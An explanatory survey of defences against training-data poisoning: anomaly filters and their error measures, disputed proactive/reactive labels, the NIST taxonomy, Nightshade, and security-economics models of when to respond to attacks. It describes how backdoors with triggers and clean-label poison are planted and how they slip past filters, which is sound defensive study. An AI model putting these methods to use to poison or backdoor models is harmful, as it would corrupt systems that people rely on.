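# Proactive and reactive defences against data poisoning, and the cost of filtering too much training data

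## Poisoning, filters and the measures used to judge them

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A training algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the model. Defenders can prepare for poisoning before they have seen any, respond once they find it, or do both. Many of their methods rely on filters that remove suspicious examples, but these filters also remove harmless ones. Which defences are worth using depends heavily on how many harmless examples the filters remove and how much harm that does.

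### How poison reaches a model

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input to one of several classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a street sign. Each training example is an input with a label that gives its class. Few organisations produce all their examples themselves. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, mention paid crowdsourcing, reviews, tweets, satisfaction ratings and purchase histories as common sources. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that automated programs scrape many large datasets from the internet without direct supervision, so an attacker need only put poisoned files online. If a service learns from its users, an attacker need only open an account to submit poisoned examples.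 Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who can add examples but not edit existing ones, since editing stored data would require a break-in.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three situations. In the first, a developer trains a model from scratch on data from outside sources. In the second, the developer downloads a model that someone else has trained and fine-tunes it, which means adapting it with a further dataset. In both cases the developer runs the training and can inspect the data first. In the third, the developer outsources the training, sending the data away and getting a finished model back. Screening the data is then a weak protection, because a malicious trainer can tamper with them afterwards and the developer never sees the data actually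 used for training.

### What attackers want

Some attacks, which researchers call indiscriminate, aim to make the model worse at everything. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though the defender in their set-up removed outliers before training. A developer who tests the model has a fair chance of noticing such an attack, because ordinary performance drops.

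A targeted attack causes errors on particular inputs that the attacker chose in advance, without affecting ordinary performance. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a sign classifier that classifies nearly all signs correctly but mistakes one specific stop sign for a speed limit sign.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used a sticker as the trigger. The training set included stop signs with the sticker, labelled as speed limits, and the finished model classified ordinary signs correctly but misclassified stop signs that carried the sticker. Planting a backdoor takes little poisoned data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned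 images, their models assigned the attacker's class to close to 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. The same models scored 92–93% on the unaltered test images, as high as a model trained on clean data.

The labels in these backdoor examples are wrong, so a person who compares pictures with labels may catch them. A clean-label poisoned example keeps its correct label and looks legitimate on inspection. In an example from Peri and colleagues, the attacker alters some frog pictures so faintly that people still see frogs, and the label "frog" is right. But the network represents these pictures with numbers close to those for one particular aeroplane, so a model that learns to call the pictures frogs also calls that aeroplane a frog. Cinà and colleagues list indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor versions of clean-label poisoning, so it can serve any of the three aims.

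### Preparing and responding

The distinction between proactive and reactive defence comes from computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning, defines reactive defences as those that aim to counter past attacks and proactive defences as those that aim to prevent future ones. Its example of a reactive contest is spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures in random noise. Because defenders who respond only to past attacks have no protection against new ones, a proactive designer works out which attacks are plausible, simulates them against the system, builds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process before release.

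Under reactive defence, Biggio and Roli list three measures:

- timely detection of new attacks, for instance with honeypots, which are online services left vulnerable on purpose to collect samples of spam and malware;
- frequent retraining on fresh data that include the recent attacks;
- checks of the model's decisions against the training data and the true labels, with human experts involved.

They divide proactive defence into two groups:

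- security by design, which assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system, and which covers both learning methods that outlying examples cannot easily sway and the detection of attacks;
- security by obscurity, which keeps information from the attacker, for instance by collecting data at unpredictable times and places, refusing access to the model or its training data, randomising the model's outputs, or detecting attempts to probe it.

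Filtering the training data, often called "data sanitisation", is a form of security by design and so counts as proactive. Detection is listed as both proactive and reactive, and the exact boundary between the two is open to dispute. A workable test is that a proactive measure is in place before anyone has detected an attack, while a reactive measure follows a detection or at least signs of one. Biggio and Roli write that in some applications reactive strategies may be more convenient and more effective than purely proactive ones.

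Suppose a company wants to train a street-sign classifier on 10,000 photographs from volunteers, and an attacker has slipped in 100 photographs of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limits. The company does not know of any attack, but it defends proactively by filtering every photograph on arrival, dropping those that look odd and training on the rest. Some of the poisoned photographs get through. Three months later, a driver reports that the system mistook a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit, and the engineers begin a reactive defence. They reproduce the fault and look for the training photographs that caused it, perhaps with a forensic tool of the kind that Cinà and colleagues mention for identifying poisoned points in retrospect. They then delete those photographs, retrain the model and check that the fault has gone. If they also teach the arrival filter to look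 for the sticker, their response helps them prepare for the next attack.

The filter discards some of the company's harmless photographs whether or not anybody attacks. The repair requires little work until the fault appears, but by then the faulty model has been on the road for three months.

### How an anomaly filter works

The company uses an anomaly filter, which scores training examples for suspiciousness and discards those beyond a threshold. According to Cinà and colleagues, the rationale is that poison must differ from the rest of the data to affect training, so it should show up as an outlier.

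The defender first represents each example as a list of numbers. Tran and colleagues could detect their backdoors in the values that a trained network computes from a photograph on the way to its answer, but the trace was too weak to detect in the pixels. They think training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the (wrong) label. This approach requires an extra round of training, since the defender trains a network on the suspect data, uses it to clean the data, and then trains again from the start.

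The next step is to give each example a score. Four methods recur:

- Distance to a class centre. The filter averages all examples of a class and scores each one by its distance from the average, ‖x − μ‖, where x stands for the example's numbers and μ for the class average. A variant, the slab filter, measures the distance only along the line between two class centres.
- Nearest-neighbour disagreement. The filter finds the k training examples most similar to the one in question, and flags it if its own label is not the most common label among them. In Peri and colleagues' example, a poisoned frog sits among aeroplanes and so stands out.
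- Spectral scores. The filter finds the direction v in which the examples of a class vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies from the class average along that direction, ((r − r̄)·v)², where r is the example's representation and r̄ the class average. Poisoned examples that share a trigger tend to create such a direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the same projection without squaring it.
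- Clustering. The filter splits each class into two groups and asks whether one of them is poison. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues use always returns two groups, even from clean data, so they add a second test, for example whether one group is much smaller than the other. They also suggest showing a person an averaged image of each group.

Poison can pull a class centre towards itself, which makes the poison look more normal. Methods that depend on distance also work less well when each example consists of very many numbers, a problem that *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) finds in both nearest-neighbour and outlier filters.

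Someone has to choose the filter's threshold. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a threshold that removes 30% of the data. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), the defender scores a small set of trusted data and sets the threshold at a percentile of those scores, which fixes the share of genuine examples that the filter should keep. Tran and colleagues ask for an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples and remove one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. With ten classes of 5,000 images and a bound of 250, this rule removes 3,750 images, or 7.5% of the set, and at most 250 of them can be poisoned. Under all three rules, the defender decides roughly how much data to remove before knowing whether any of it is poisoned. The nearest-neighbour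 filter has no such threshold, but Peri and colleagues describe its k as a way to trade missed poison against discarded clean images.

Finally the filter discards everything beyond the threshold, and the model trains on what remains.

### Counting what a filter does

Researchers who test a filter plant the poison themselves, so they know which examples are poisoned and can count how many of each kind the filter removes. Suppose the company's filter removes 90 of the 100 poisoned photographs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

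| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison recall | Share of the poisoned examples that the filter removes | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Clean removal rate | Share of the harmless examples that the filter removes | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |
| Removal precision | Share of the removed examples that really were poisoned | 90 of 585, or about 15% |

When 1% of the photographs in a training set are poisoned, even a filter that catches 90% of the poison and spares 95% of the clean data removes mostly harmless photographs. They make up more than five in six of its removals, because clean photographs outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1. This proportion grows as poison becomes rarer. The filter is still useful, because it reduces the poisoned share of the data from 1% to about 0.1%.

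Two further measures describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unattacked inputs. Attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wanted. For backdoors, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) computes it by adding the trigger to test examples from every class except the attacker's target class and counting how many the model then assigns to the target. Including examples from the target class would make correct answers look like successful attacks. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) treats a backdoor as successful when clean accuracy stays near that of an unpoisoned model and the attack success rate exceeds 50%. A good defence brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

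Poison recall alone does not determine the attack success rate. Ten poisoned photographs remain in the company's dataset, and whether that is enough for the attack to succeed depends on the attack. A researcher can measure the success rate by training a model on the filtered data and testing it with the trigger. The company cannot run this test because it does not know the trigger. It also does not know which photographs were poisoned, so it cannot calculate its filter's recall or precision. It can directly observe only that the filter removed 585 photographs.

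Throughput is how much usable training data a pipeline delivers for a given amount of time, computing and review. The company's filter reduces the output from 10,000 photographs to 9,415 and requires extra computing to score them. If a person spends a minute checking each flagged photograph before deletion, the review takes nearly ten hours, more than eight of them on harmless pictures. The review could save many of the 495 harmless pictures, but it would also let clean-label poison through, because it looks normal.

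Papers use the term "false-positive rate" in different ways. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* defines it as the fraction of harmless examples that the filter wrongly flags, which is the clean removal rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses it for the share of flagged examples that were clean. The company's filter has a false-positive rate of 5% by the first definition and about 85% by the second. *SAGE* (2026) uses "false positives" for the number of clean images removed. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if they share a denominator. Even a low rate by the first definition can go with poor precision. *TED-LaST* (2025), a method for detecting backdoor inputs, sets its threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% and describes that level as acceptable in practice. The company's filter has the same rate, but its precision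 is 15%.

The two definitions differ most when the data contains no poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) includes tests on entirely clean data, where every removal is a mistake. On CC3M, a collection of captioned images, its filter removed 5% of the examples. This is a false-positive rate of 5% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

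## Surveys and incident reports on why attacks and defences are hard to classify

Researchers disagree about the names of defences as well as the names of error rates. For example, surveys from several fields cover the filter that removes suspicious examples before training. Biggio and Roli classify it as proactive, while later authors call it, or something close to it, reactive, pre-emptive or passive.

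### One measure, four labels

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, reviews 86 studies on reinforcement learning, in which a system such as a self-driving car tries out actions and learns from rewards. The survey uses the distinction between reactive and proactive defences made by Biggio and Roli, who are among its co-authors, but it lists sanitisation as reactive.

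Part of the explanation is that "sanitisation" changes meaning. For Biggio and Roli it means removing attacks from the training data. Demontis and colleagues define it as cleaning the inputs of an already trained system, such as sensor readings that an attacker has tampered with. Such a defence acts when the attack arrives, so "reactive" fits. But they use the term more broadly in their table of defences, where four of the six entries involving sanitisation are directed at poisoning. One tries to recover the true rewards from falsified ones, and another removes a backdoor from a trained model.

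Demontis and colleagues also define "reactive" in two ways. They first define a reactive defence as one that addresses existing rather than future attacks. Later they classify defences by stage, with proactive ones working during training and reactive ones during testing or deployment. A filter on training data is proactive under the second definition, but under the first it could be either, depending on whether the defender built it in response to an attack.

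Whether a defence is labelled proactive or reactive affects how researchers test it. Demontis and colleagues recommend judging proactive defences by how well the system holds up under attack and how much ordinary performance it loses. For reactive defences, they recommend measuring false positives and false negatives, the speed of the response and the recovery afterwards. A training-data filter needs tests from both groups because it discards harmless examples and also changes the finished model. An evaluator who labels it proactive and uses only the first group of tests may never count the harmless examples it discards.

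*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers systems that choose products or news for users. Attackers poison these systems mainly through fake accounts that click on or rate chosen items. The survey describes filtering as pre-emptive, because it removes fake users and suspicious records before the system learns from them. Robust training is a second line of defence, which limits the influence of bad examples that get past the filter.

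Of the three kinds of pre-emptive filter in the survey, only supervised anomaly filtering depends on earlier detections, because it learns from past records labelled "malicious" or "normal". Of the other two, one groups similar records and removes groups of unusual size or composition, and the other uses a statistical model to score how likely each record is to be malicious.

The label "passive" comes from *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which takes its scheme from the 2022 survey *Threats to Training*. Passive defences reduce the effect of poison by removing or relabelling it. They include poison filters and repairs to a finished model, such as deleting parts of a neural network that the poison has affected. Active defences act before the poison has taken effect. They include robust training and other preprocessing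 of the data, such as adding varied copies of examples so that the model generalises better.

Losada and colleagues place robust training before the poisoning, while Wang and colleagues place it after the poison has entered the system. Both can be correct because the two groups measure from different events. Robust training starts after poisoned examples have reached the dataset but before they have shaped a model.

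Even within one scheme, techniques that start with nearly the same preparation can fall into different categories. For example, a defender can split a dataset into parts and train a separate model on each. If the defender compares the models to find and remove bad data, Losada and colleagues classify the method as a passive filter. If the defender keeps all the data and combines the models' answers, so that poison in one part affects only one vote, the method resembles the ensembles they list under active robust training.

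Qi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, use "proactive" in yet another sense. They want the defender to interfere with training so that the poison stands out. They contrast this with "post-hoc" detection, used by the spectral and clustering filters in the previous section, in which the defender allows any backdoor to form and then looks for traces of it. They object that the traces may be faint when there is little poison, and that an attacker who knows the method can suppress them.

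The paper's own method, confusion training, requires a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean, as few as 500 for CIFAR-10. The defender gives these examples random labels and trains a network on them together with the suspect data, with more weight on the random labels. This breaks the ordinary connection between what a picture shows and its label, so the network fails to learn most of the clean examples. The connection between the attacker's trigger and the attacker's class survives, because none of the randomly labelled pictures contains the trigger. Any examples the network still fits are therefore suspect. In the paper's tests, the method outperformed 11 other defences.

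Confusion training and the post-hoc filters both start from data that may already contain poison, and both can finish before anyone deploys a model, so both are proactive under Biggio and Roli's division. Qi and colleagues use "proactive" differently, to mean that the defender shapes the evidence instead of waiting for it.

| Work | Measure | Label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Removing outliers from training data | Proactive | It aims to prevent future attacks |
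| Demontis and colleagues | Cleaning inputs, rewards or models | Reactive | It counters an existing attack |
| Wang and colleagues | Removing fake users and suspicious records | Pre-emptive | It comes before training |
| Losada and colleagues | Removing or relabelling poisoned data | Passive | It reduces the effect of poison that is already there |
| Qi and colleagues | Altering training so that poison stands out | Proactive | The defender shapes the evidence |

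### The questions behind the labels

"Proactive" and "reactive" can describe three different things: when the defence acts, whether anyone has detected an attack, and whether the defence assumes a particular type of attack. These vary independently, so one pair of labels cannot express all three.

The street-sign company from the previous section shows that the timing of a defence doesn't determine what prompted it or what it assumes about the poison. The company's original filter acts before training, responds to no detected attack, and assumes only that poison looks unusual. After a driver reports the misread stop sign, the engineers teach the filter to look for the sticker. The updated filter still acts before training, so in its timing it is as pre-emptive as the original. But it is also reactive, because it responds to a detected attack, and it now assumes a trigger with a known appearance.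 It may miss an attack that uses a strip of tape instead, but it is proactive against any later attack that uses the same sticker, because it is already in place.

Confusion training does not require the defender to have detected an attack, but the defender must assume that the poison is a backdoor with a trigger, since the method works by preserving the link between trigger and class. The defence that Losada and colleagues chose for their experiment makes a weaker assumption. It assigns every example to one of several parts by a fixed rule, trains a model on each part and takes their consensus. The poison can take any form, as long as it reaches too few parts to change the consensus.

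Assumptions about the type of attack are the easiest of the three to overlook, because neither "proactive" nor "reactive" indicates which attack a defence is meant for. Adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly retrains a system on simulated attacks, appears in 18 of the 37 entries in the table by Demontis and colleagues, almost always as proactive. Only one of the 18 is marked as a defence against poisoning, and most of the others protect a finished system against manipulated inputs. A designer who chose adversarial training because it was labelled proactive would probably not get the protection they wanted against poisoned data.

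### Why an anomaly does not reveal its cause

Attacks are also hard to classify because the defender sees the data but not the person who made them. If the company receives a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, labelled "speed limit", an attacker may have sent it, or a volunteer may have pressed the wrong button. A photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow may score just as high on an anomaly filter, although its label is correct and the company needs pictures like it. The same problem arises with the large collections of text used to train language models. The writer of a web page that makes a false claim about a medicine may have been lying, careless or out of date.

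A better filter does not remove this difficulty if it inspects only the example, because its score s(x, y) depends only on the input x and the label y. If two volunteers submit the same photograph with the same wrong label, one by accident and one on purpose, both submissions get the same score, and no amount of computing can separate them.

The defender has to look at other evidence, such as who sent the photographs and when. If a hundred photographs of stickered signs came from three accounts opened in the same week, the company could reasonably suspect an attack. If they came from long-standing volunteers in one town, it might check whether stickers are common on signs there. These records help, but they are also indirect evidence of intent.

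Wang and colleagues describe CopyAttack, an attack that copies the profiles of real users from one recommender system into another. Because each profile records a real person's honest choices, a filter that looks for unnatural behaviour has little to detect.

A model learns the same false rule from a hundred photographs mislabelled by a confused volunteer as from a hundred mislabelled by an attacker, and the company would want to remove both sets. But the cause of the mislabelling affects what the company does next. A confused volunteer needs clearer instructions, while an attacker may come back with a new trick. If a photograph is rare but correct, the company should keep it.

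### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks to give researchers and industry a common language. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), includes intent in its definitions. An availability violation is deliberate interference that keeps people from getting timely and reliable service from a system, and an integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes the system produce what the attacker wants. The taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. A defender who has an odd photograph but knows nothing about its sender therefore cannot yet tell whether any of the categories applies.

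Even when something is clearly an attack, it can belong under several headings. The index for predictive systems, which include classifiers, lists clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, with the same identification number. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model instead of its data, appears under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks, with a different number under each. The index for generative systems, which produce text or images, lists data poisoning under availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy.

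The overlap occurs because the headings mostly name what an attack harms, while the entries mostly name how the attacker proceeds, and one method can do several kinds of harm. "Supply chain" is an exception, since it names where the attack enters. A backdoor in a model that a company downloads could thus count as a supply-chain attack because of its origin and as an integrity violation because of its effect.

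A defender who finds clean-label poison would have to know the attacker's aim to decide which heading it belongs under, and the attacker may have more than one aim. Wang and colleagues describe attacks on recommender systems that try both to make recommendations worse in general and to promote one product, with weights that set the balance between the two.

The double listings have practical consequences. In a presentation of the 2025 edition, Vassilev says NIST's index is meant to provide exact references to attacks and mitigations and to help companies that build compliance-checking products. A product that counted identification numbers would count model poisoning three times and clean-label poisoning once, although both appear under several headings.

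In June 2025 NIST added a notice to the web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, reporting an error on the page of the document that contains most of the index for predictive systems. The notice does not specify the error, so individual entries there may change. The overlap also appears elsewhere in the document. The main text says that model poisoning can serve both availability and integrity attacks, and the diagram of attacks on predictive systems places clean-label poisoning in both groups.

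### Protest, self-defence and sabotage

Even when someone admits to altering data, people disagree about what to call it. The best-known tool for this is Nightshade, which researchers in Chicago presented in 2023. It changes a picture too slightly for people to notice, but a model trained on enough such pictures may confuse a dog with a cat. Artists apply it to their work before posting online.

Under the definition used here, this is data poisoning, but supporters see it as self-defence. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Catalan newspaper, describes it as a way for artists to protect their work from unauthorised data mining. On this reading, a developer who takes the picture without permission is responsible for the result and could have avoided the harm by leaving the picture alone.

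Some activists want to do more than protect their own pictures. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to feed AI systems misleading material until they become less useful. Some members propose flooding the internet with misleading AI-generated content, and others discuss uploading corrupted information in the hope that future models will absorb it. They argue that unreliable models would discourage companies from collecting creative work and building ever larger systems.

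The main objection is that the campaign would be most likely to harm people who have no part in the dispute. TechRadar considers large commercial models hard to poison because their developers filter and review data at length. It sees more danger for systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies because these often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. Segre reports a related legal debate about whether preventive sabotage is legitimate, and whether an artist could be liable if an altered model injures a third party.

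The self-defence argument is stronger for Nightshade than for the wider campaign. An artist who alters her own picture affects, at least at first, only those who copy it, while flooding the internet with falsehoods affects every reader and developer, including developers who respect copyright. But the distinction is not always clear, since a fan may repost an altered picture without knowing what it contains, and the picture can still mislead a model.

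The artist's motive is irrelevant to a filter, but it matters for the developer's wider response. A developer can reduce the conflict with artists by asking for permission, paying for licences or leaving their work out of the training data, but these steps would not stop a criminal who wants a backdoor in a bank's software.

### What a wrong category costs

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires both prevention of and response to attempts to manipulate training data. It applies to high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Article 10, as Segre summarises it, adds strict practices for checking where data come from and how the developer collected them. These checks can supply information about origin that the examples themselves lack. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending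 law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

A developer who follows both articles still has to choose particular defences, and misunderstanding the attack can make a sound defence useless. Developers often misjudge the attack's route. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code of the training software as well as through the data. The resulting model may behave the same way in both cases, but a data filter cannot catch the tampered code.

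Recommender systems are a similar case. In a decentralised system, users' records stay on their own devices, and each device sends only proposed changes to the shared model. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who falsify these changes directly. A central filter designed to detect fake customers from their clicks would not work here, because the clicks stay on the devices.

Mistakes about the type of poison are harder to notice, because the defence appears to work. Suppose the driver's report had concerned one particular stop sign with nothing stuck to it. The company's engineers, who have read about backdoors, search the training data for a trigger, find none, conclude that the data are clean and blame bad light. But the attacker used clean-label poison aimed at that one sign. The altered photographs have correct labels and no trigger, so even a thorough search for triggers misses them,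 and they remain in the dataset for the next round of training.

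## Theory on when to prepare and when to respond

No developer can afford to prepare for every kind of poisoning, and money spent preparing for the wrong kind is wasted. A developer could instead spend little at first, then pay for defences against the attacks that occur. Two models from general computer security show when this makes sense. Neither concerns training data, so applying them to poisoning requires some care.

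### A defender who learns from attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) challenges the usual advice to security managers, which is to find weaknesses before attackers do. It compares two defenders with the same budget: a proactive one that knows the whole system in advance and commits to a fixed plan, and a reactive one that starts with no knowledge and reallocates its budget after each attack.

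The model represents the system as a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting point, and the attacker collects a reward at each point along it. The defender divides a budget B among the edges. Using an edge e costs the attacker d(e)/w(e), where d(e) is the money the defender has spent on that edge and w(e) is its attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Spending more makes an attack more expensive but never impossible. Barth and colleagues compare defending an edge to walling off a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height.

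In each round the defender sets the allocation. The attacker, who knows the allocation, then chooses a path, pays the cost and collects the rewards. Afterwards the defender learns which edges the attacker used and how large their surfaces are, but never learns the rewards and knows nothing about edges that nobody has attacked. The attacker may know the defender's whole strategy and does not have to be rational.

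The reactive defender follows a fixed rule. After t attacks, let n(e) be the number of attacks that used edge e, and let K be the number of edges that attacks have revealed. Each revealed edge gets the weight

g^(n(e)/w(e)), where g = 1 + √(2 log K / (t + 1)),

and its share of the budget is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The logarithm is the natural one. (Barth and colleagues write β for 1/g.) Every attack on an edge therefore raises its share. Because g falls towards 1 as t grows, one more attack moves a lot of money early on and little later, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest attack.

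### The rule at work

Suppose the street-sign company has 100 hours a month for checking data, and poisoned photographs can arrive through volunteers' uploads, a purchased dataset or a labelling contractor. Each of these three routes is a single edge with a surface of 1. Suppose, for now, that the company discovers every attack by the end of the month.

| Month | Hours on uploads | Hours on purchased data | Hours on contractor | Route attacked | Attacker's cost |
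|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Uploads | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Purchased data | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Uploads | 50 |
| 4 | 61 | 39 | 0 | Uploads | 61 |
| 5 | 70 | 30 | 0 | Contractor | 0 |
| 6 | 56 | 22 | 22 | | |

In month 2 the company knows of only one route and puts all its hours there, so the attacker uses another route and meets no defence. By month 4 there have been three attacks on two known routes, which gives g ≈ 1.59. Uploads, with two attacks, have a weight of 1.59² ≈ 2.52, and purchased data, with one, has a weight of 1.59. Uploads therefore get 2.52/(2.52 + 1.59), or 61%, of the hours. When the company learns of the contractor route in month 5, it moves hours there from both of the others.

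Over the five months, the attacker spent 111. The best fixed plan for this sequence of attacks would have kept all 100 hours on uploads and made the attacker spend 300. The reactive company did worse than that plan by about 38 a month.

### The bound and why it holds

Barth and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks. For any sequence of attacks and any fixed plan,

(average attacker profit against the reactive defender) − (average attacker profit against the fixed plan) ≤ B√(log|E| / 2T) + B(log|E| + m)/T.

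Profit is reward minus cost, and the averages run over T rounds. B is the budget, |E| is the number of edges in the system, including those still hidden, and m is the average of 1/w(e) over all edges. For the company's three routes and 100 hours, the bound is about 75 a month after five attacks, 9.5 after a hundred and 2.6 after a thousand.

The proof compares both defenders on the same attacks, so the rewards cancel and only the attacker's costs matter. A defender with a fixed plan can impose high costs only by spending on edges that attackers use often. But frequent attacks also raise the weights of those edges, so the reactive defender shifts its budget there too.

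A standard argument from online learning, the theory of repeated decisions with feedback, makes this precise. Each attack increases the total weight roughly in proportion to the share of the budget on the attacked edge, which also determines the attacker's cost. The total weight is always at least that of the most attacked edge, so if attackers have used one edge many times, the total must be large, and it can only have grown through attacks that cost them something. The total shortfall grows roughly with √T, so the shortfall per round tends to zero. Barth and colleagues extend the argument to hidden edges, which are undefended when first attacked. This happens once per edge and accounts for the term with m.

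They prove a similar result for return on attack, which is the attacker's total reward divided by the total cost. For any α > 0, the return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed plan, provided that

T ≥ ((13/√2)(1 + 1/α)W)² log|E|,

where W is the sum of the surfaces of the edges that leave the starting point. For the company W is 3. By this formula, about 3,300 attacks are enough to guarantee that the attacker's return is at most double, and about 101,000 to bring it within 10%. The company might do well much sooner, but the theorem does not promise it.

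No reactive rule could avoid the steep growth for small α. Barth and colleagues imagine an attacker who tosses a coin each round to choose between two identical edges. The defender can't predict the next attack from past ones, but by chance one edge gets more attacks than the other, and the gap grows with √T. A planner who happened to defend the more-attacked edge does better than every reactive defender.

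The planner in these comparisons has complete knowledge of the system. Real planners have to guess, and Barth and colleagues show how badly guessing can turn out. If the reward lies behind one of the company's three routes and the planner does not know which, the sensible plan is to put a third of the hours on each. The attacker then needs only a third of the effort that a well-informed planner would have forced on them. The reactive defender finds the right route by watching where the attacks come, and does not spend money defending against attacks that never happen.

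### Waiting for the weakest link

In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) also find that it can be rational to wait, but start from different assumptions. Their defender protects one asset against n threats and can buy a defence against each at a known price. The defender does not know how much each attack costs the attacker. It can rank the threats by expected cost, but the true costs differ from the expected ones by a random error of typical size σ. The attacker knows the true costs, chooses the cheapest undefended threat, and attacks only if the attack is profitable.

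Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can buy more after each round. They assume an asset worth $1 million, 25 threats and a loss of $25,000 per attack.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences bought, single chance | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending | Defences bought at first, with later chances | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
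|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, a defender gains nothing by waiting. At σ = 1, the patient defender suffers more attacks but earns a much better return, because its later purchases fix weaknesses that attacks have revealed. At σ = 4, a defender who can buy defences only once does not know where to spend and buys nothing. Even at σ = 8, the patient defender buys three defences before the first attack, so the best policy in this calculation always includes some preparation.

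Böhme and Moore illustrate the pattern with British payment cards. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as expected. But fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the card present rose steeply, and the banks had not foreseen how fast criminals would switch. Many banks then introduced card readers for online payments.

When defences require a large, unrecoverable investment, moderate uncertainty favours more preparation than the table suggests. The model includes only the defender's own losses, but a poisoned sign classifier that misreads a stop sign can injure people who do not share in the company's savings. Böhme and Moore accept that public policy may have to correct for such losses.

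A defender can also spend money to reduce the uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include spending on secure engineering before release, which helps the defender learn about the system's weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. Records of who supplied each training example could have a similar effect, since they would show which suppliers a stranger could most easily imitate.

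### Whether the models fit poisoning

Barth and colleagues give two conditions for their result: the defender can survive several attacks and can move the budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender sees each attack, but all three requirements are doubtful for data poisoning.

A drop in general accuracy can reveal indiscriminate poisoning. But Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that defenders have "no real way of noticing" attacks on chosen inputs, including backdoors, and must defend without adapting to the particular case. This is plausible, since a model that is right on 92% of 10,000 test images already makes 800 mistakes, and a targeted attack adds one more only if the chosen image is in the test set.

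Attacks that leave no sign can keep a reactive defender from ever adapting. Suppose the attacks through the contractor in the company's example go undetected. The rule then never counts them and never assigns any hours to the contractor route. Each attack costs the attacker nothing, whereas it would have cost 100 under a plan that put all its hours on that route. The gap is still 100 per attack after a thousand months, so the bound no longer holds. Visible attacks elsewhere make this worse by drawing checkers to the wrong place. An attacker who understood this could send crude poison through the upload form as a distraction.

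The claim by Geiping and colleagues is too strong if it covers a model's whole life. Someone may notice a backdoor once the attacker uses it, like the driver who reported the stop sign with the sticker. But by then the harm has begun, and a wrong answer does not show how the poison got in. The engineers still have to trace the fault to particular photographs, and they may not succeed. By contrast, the defender in the model by Barth and colleagues learns the attacker's complete path after every round without having to investigate.

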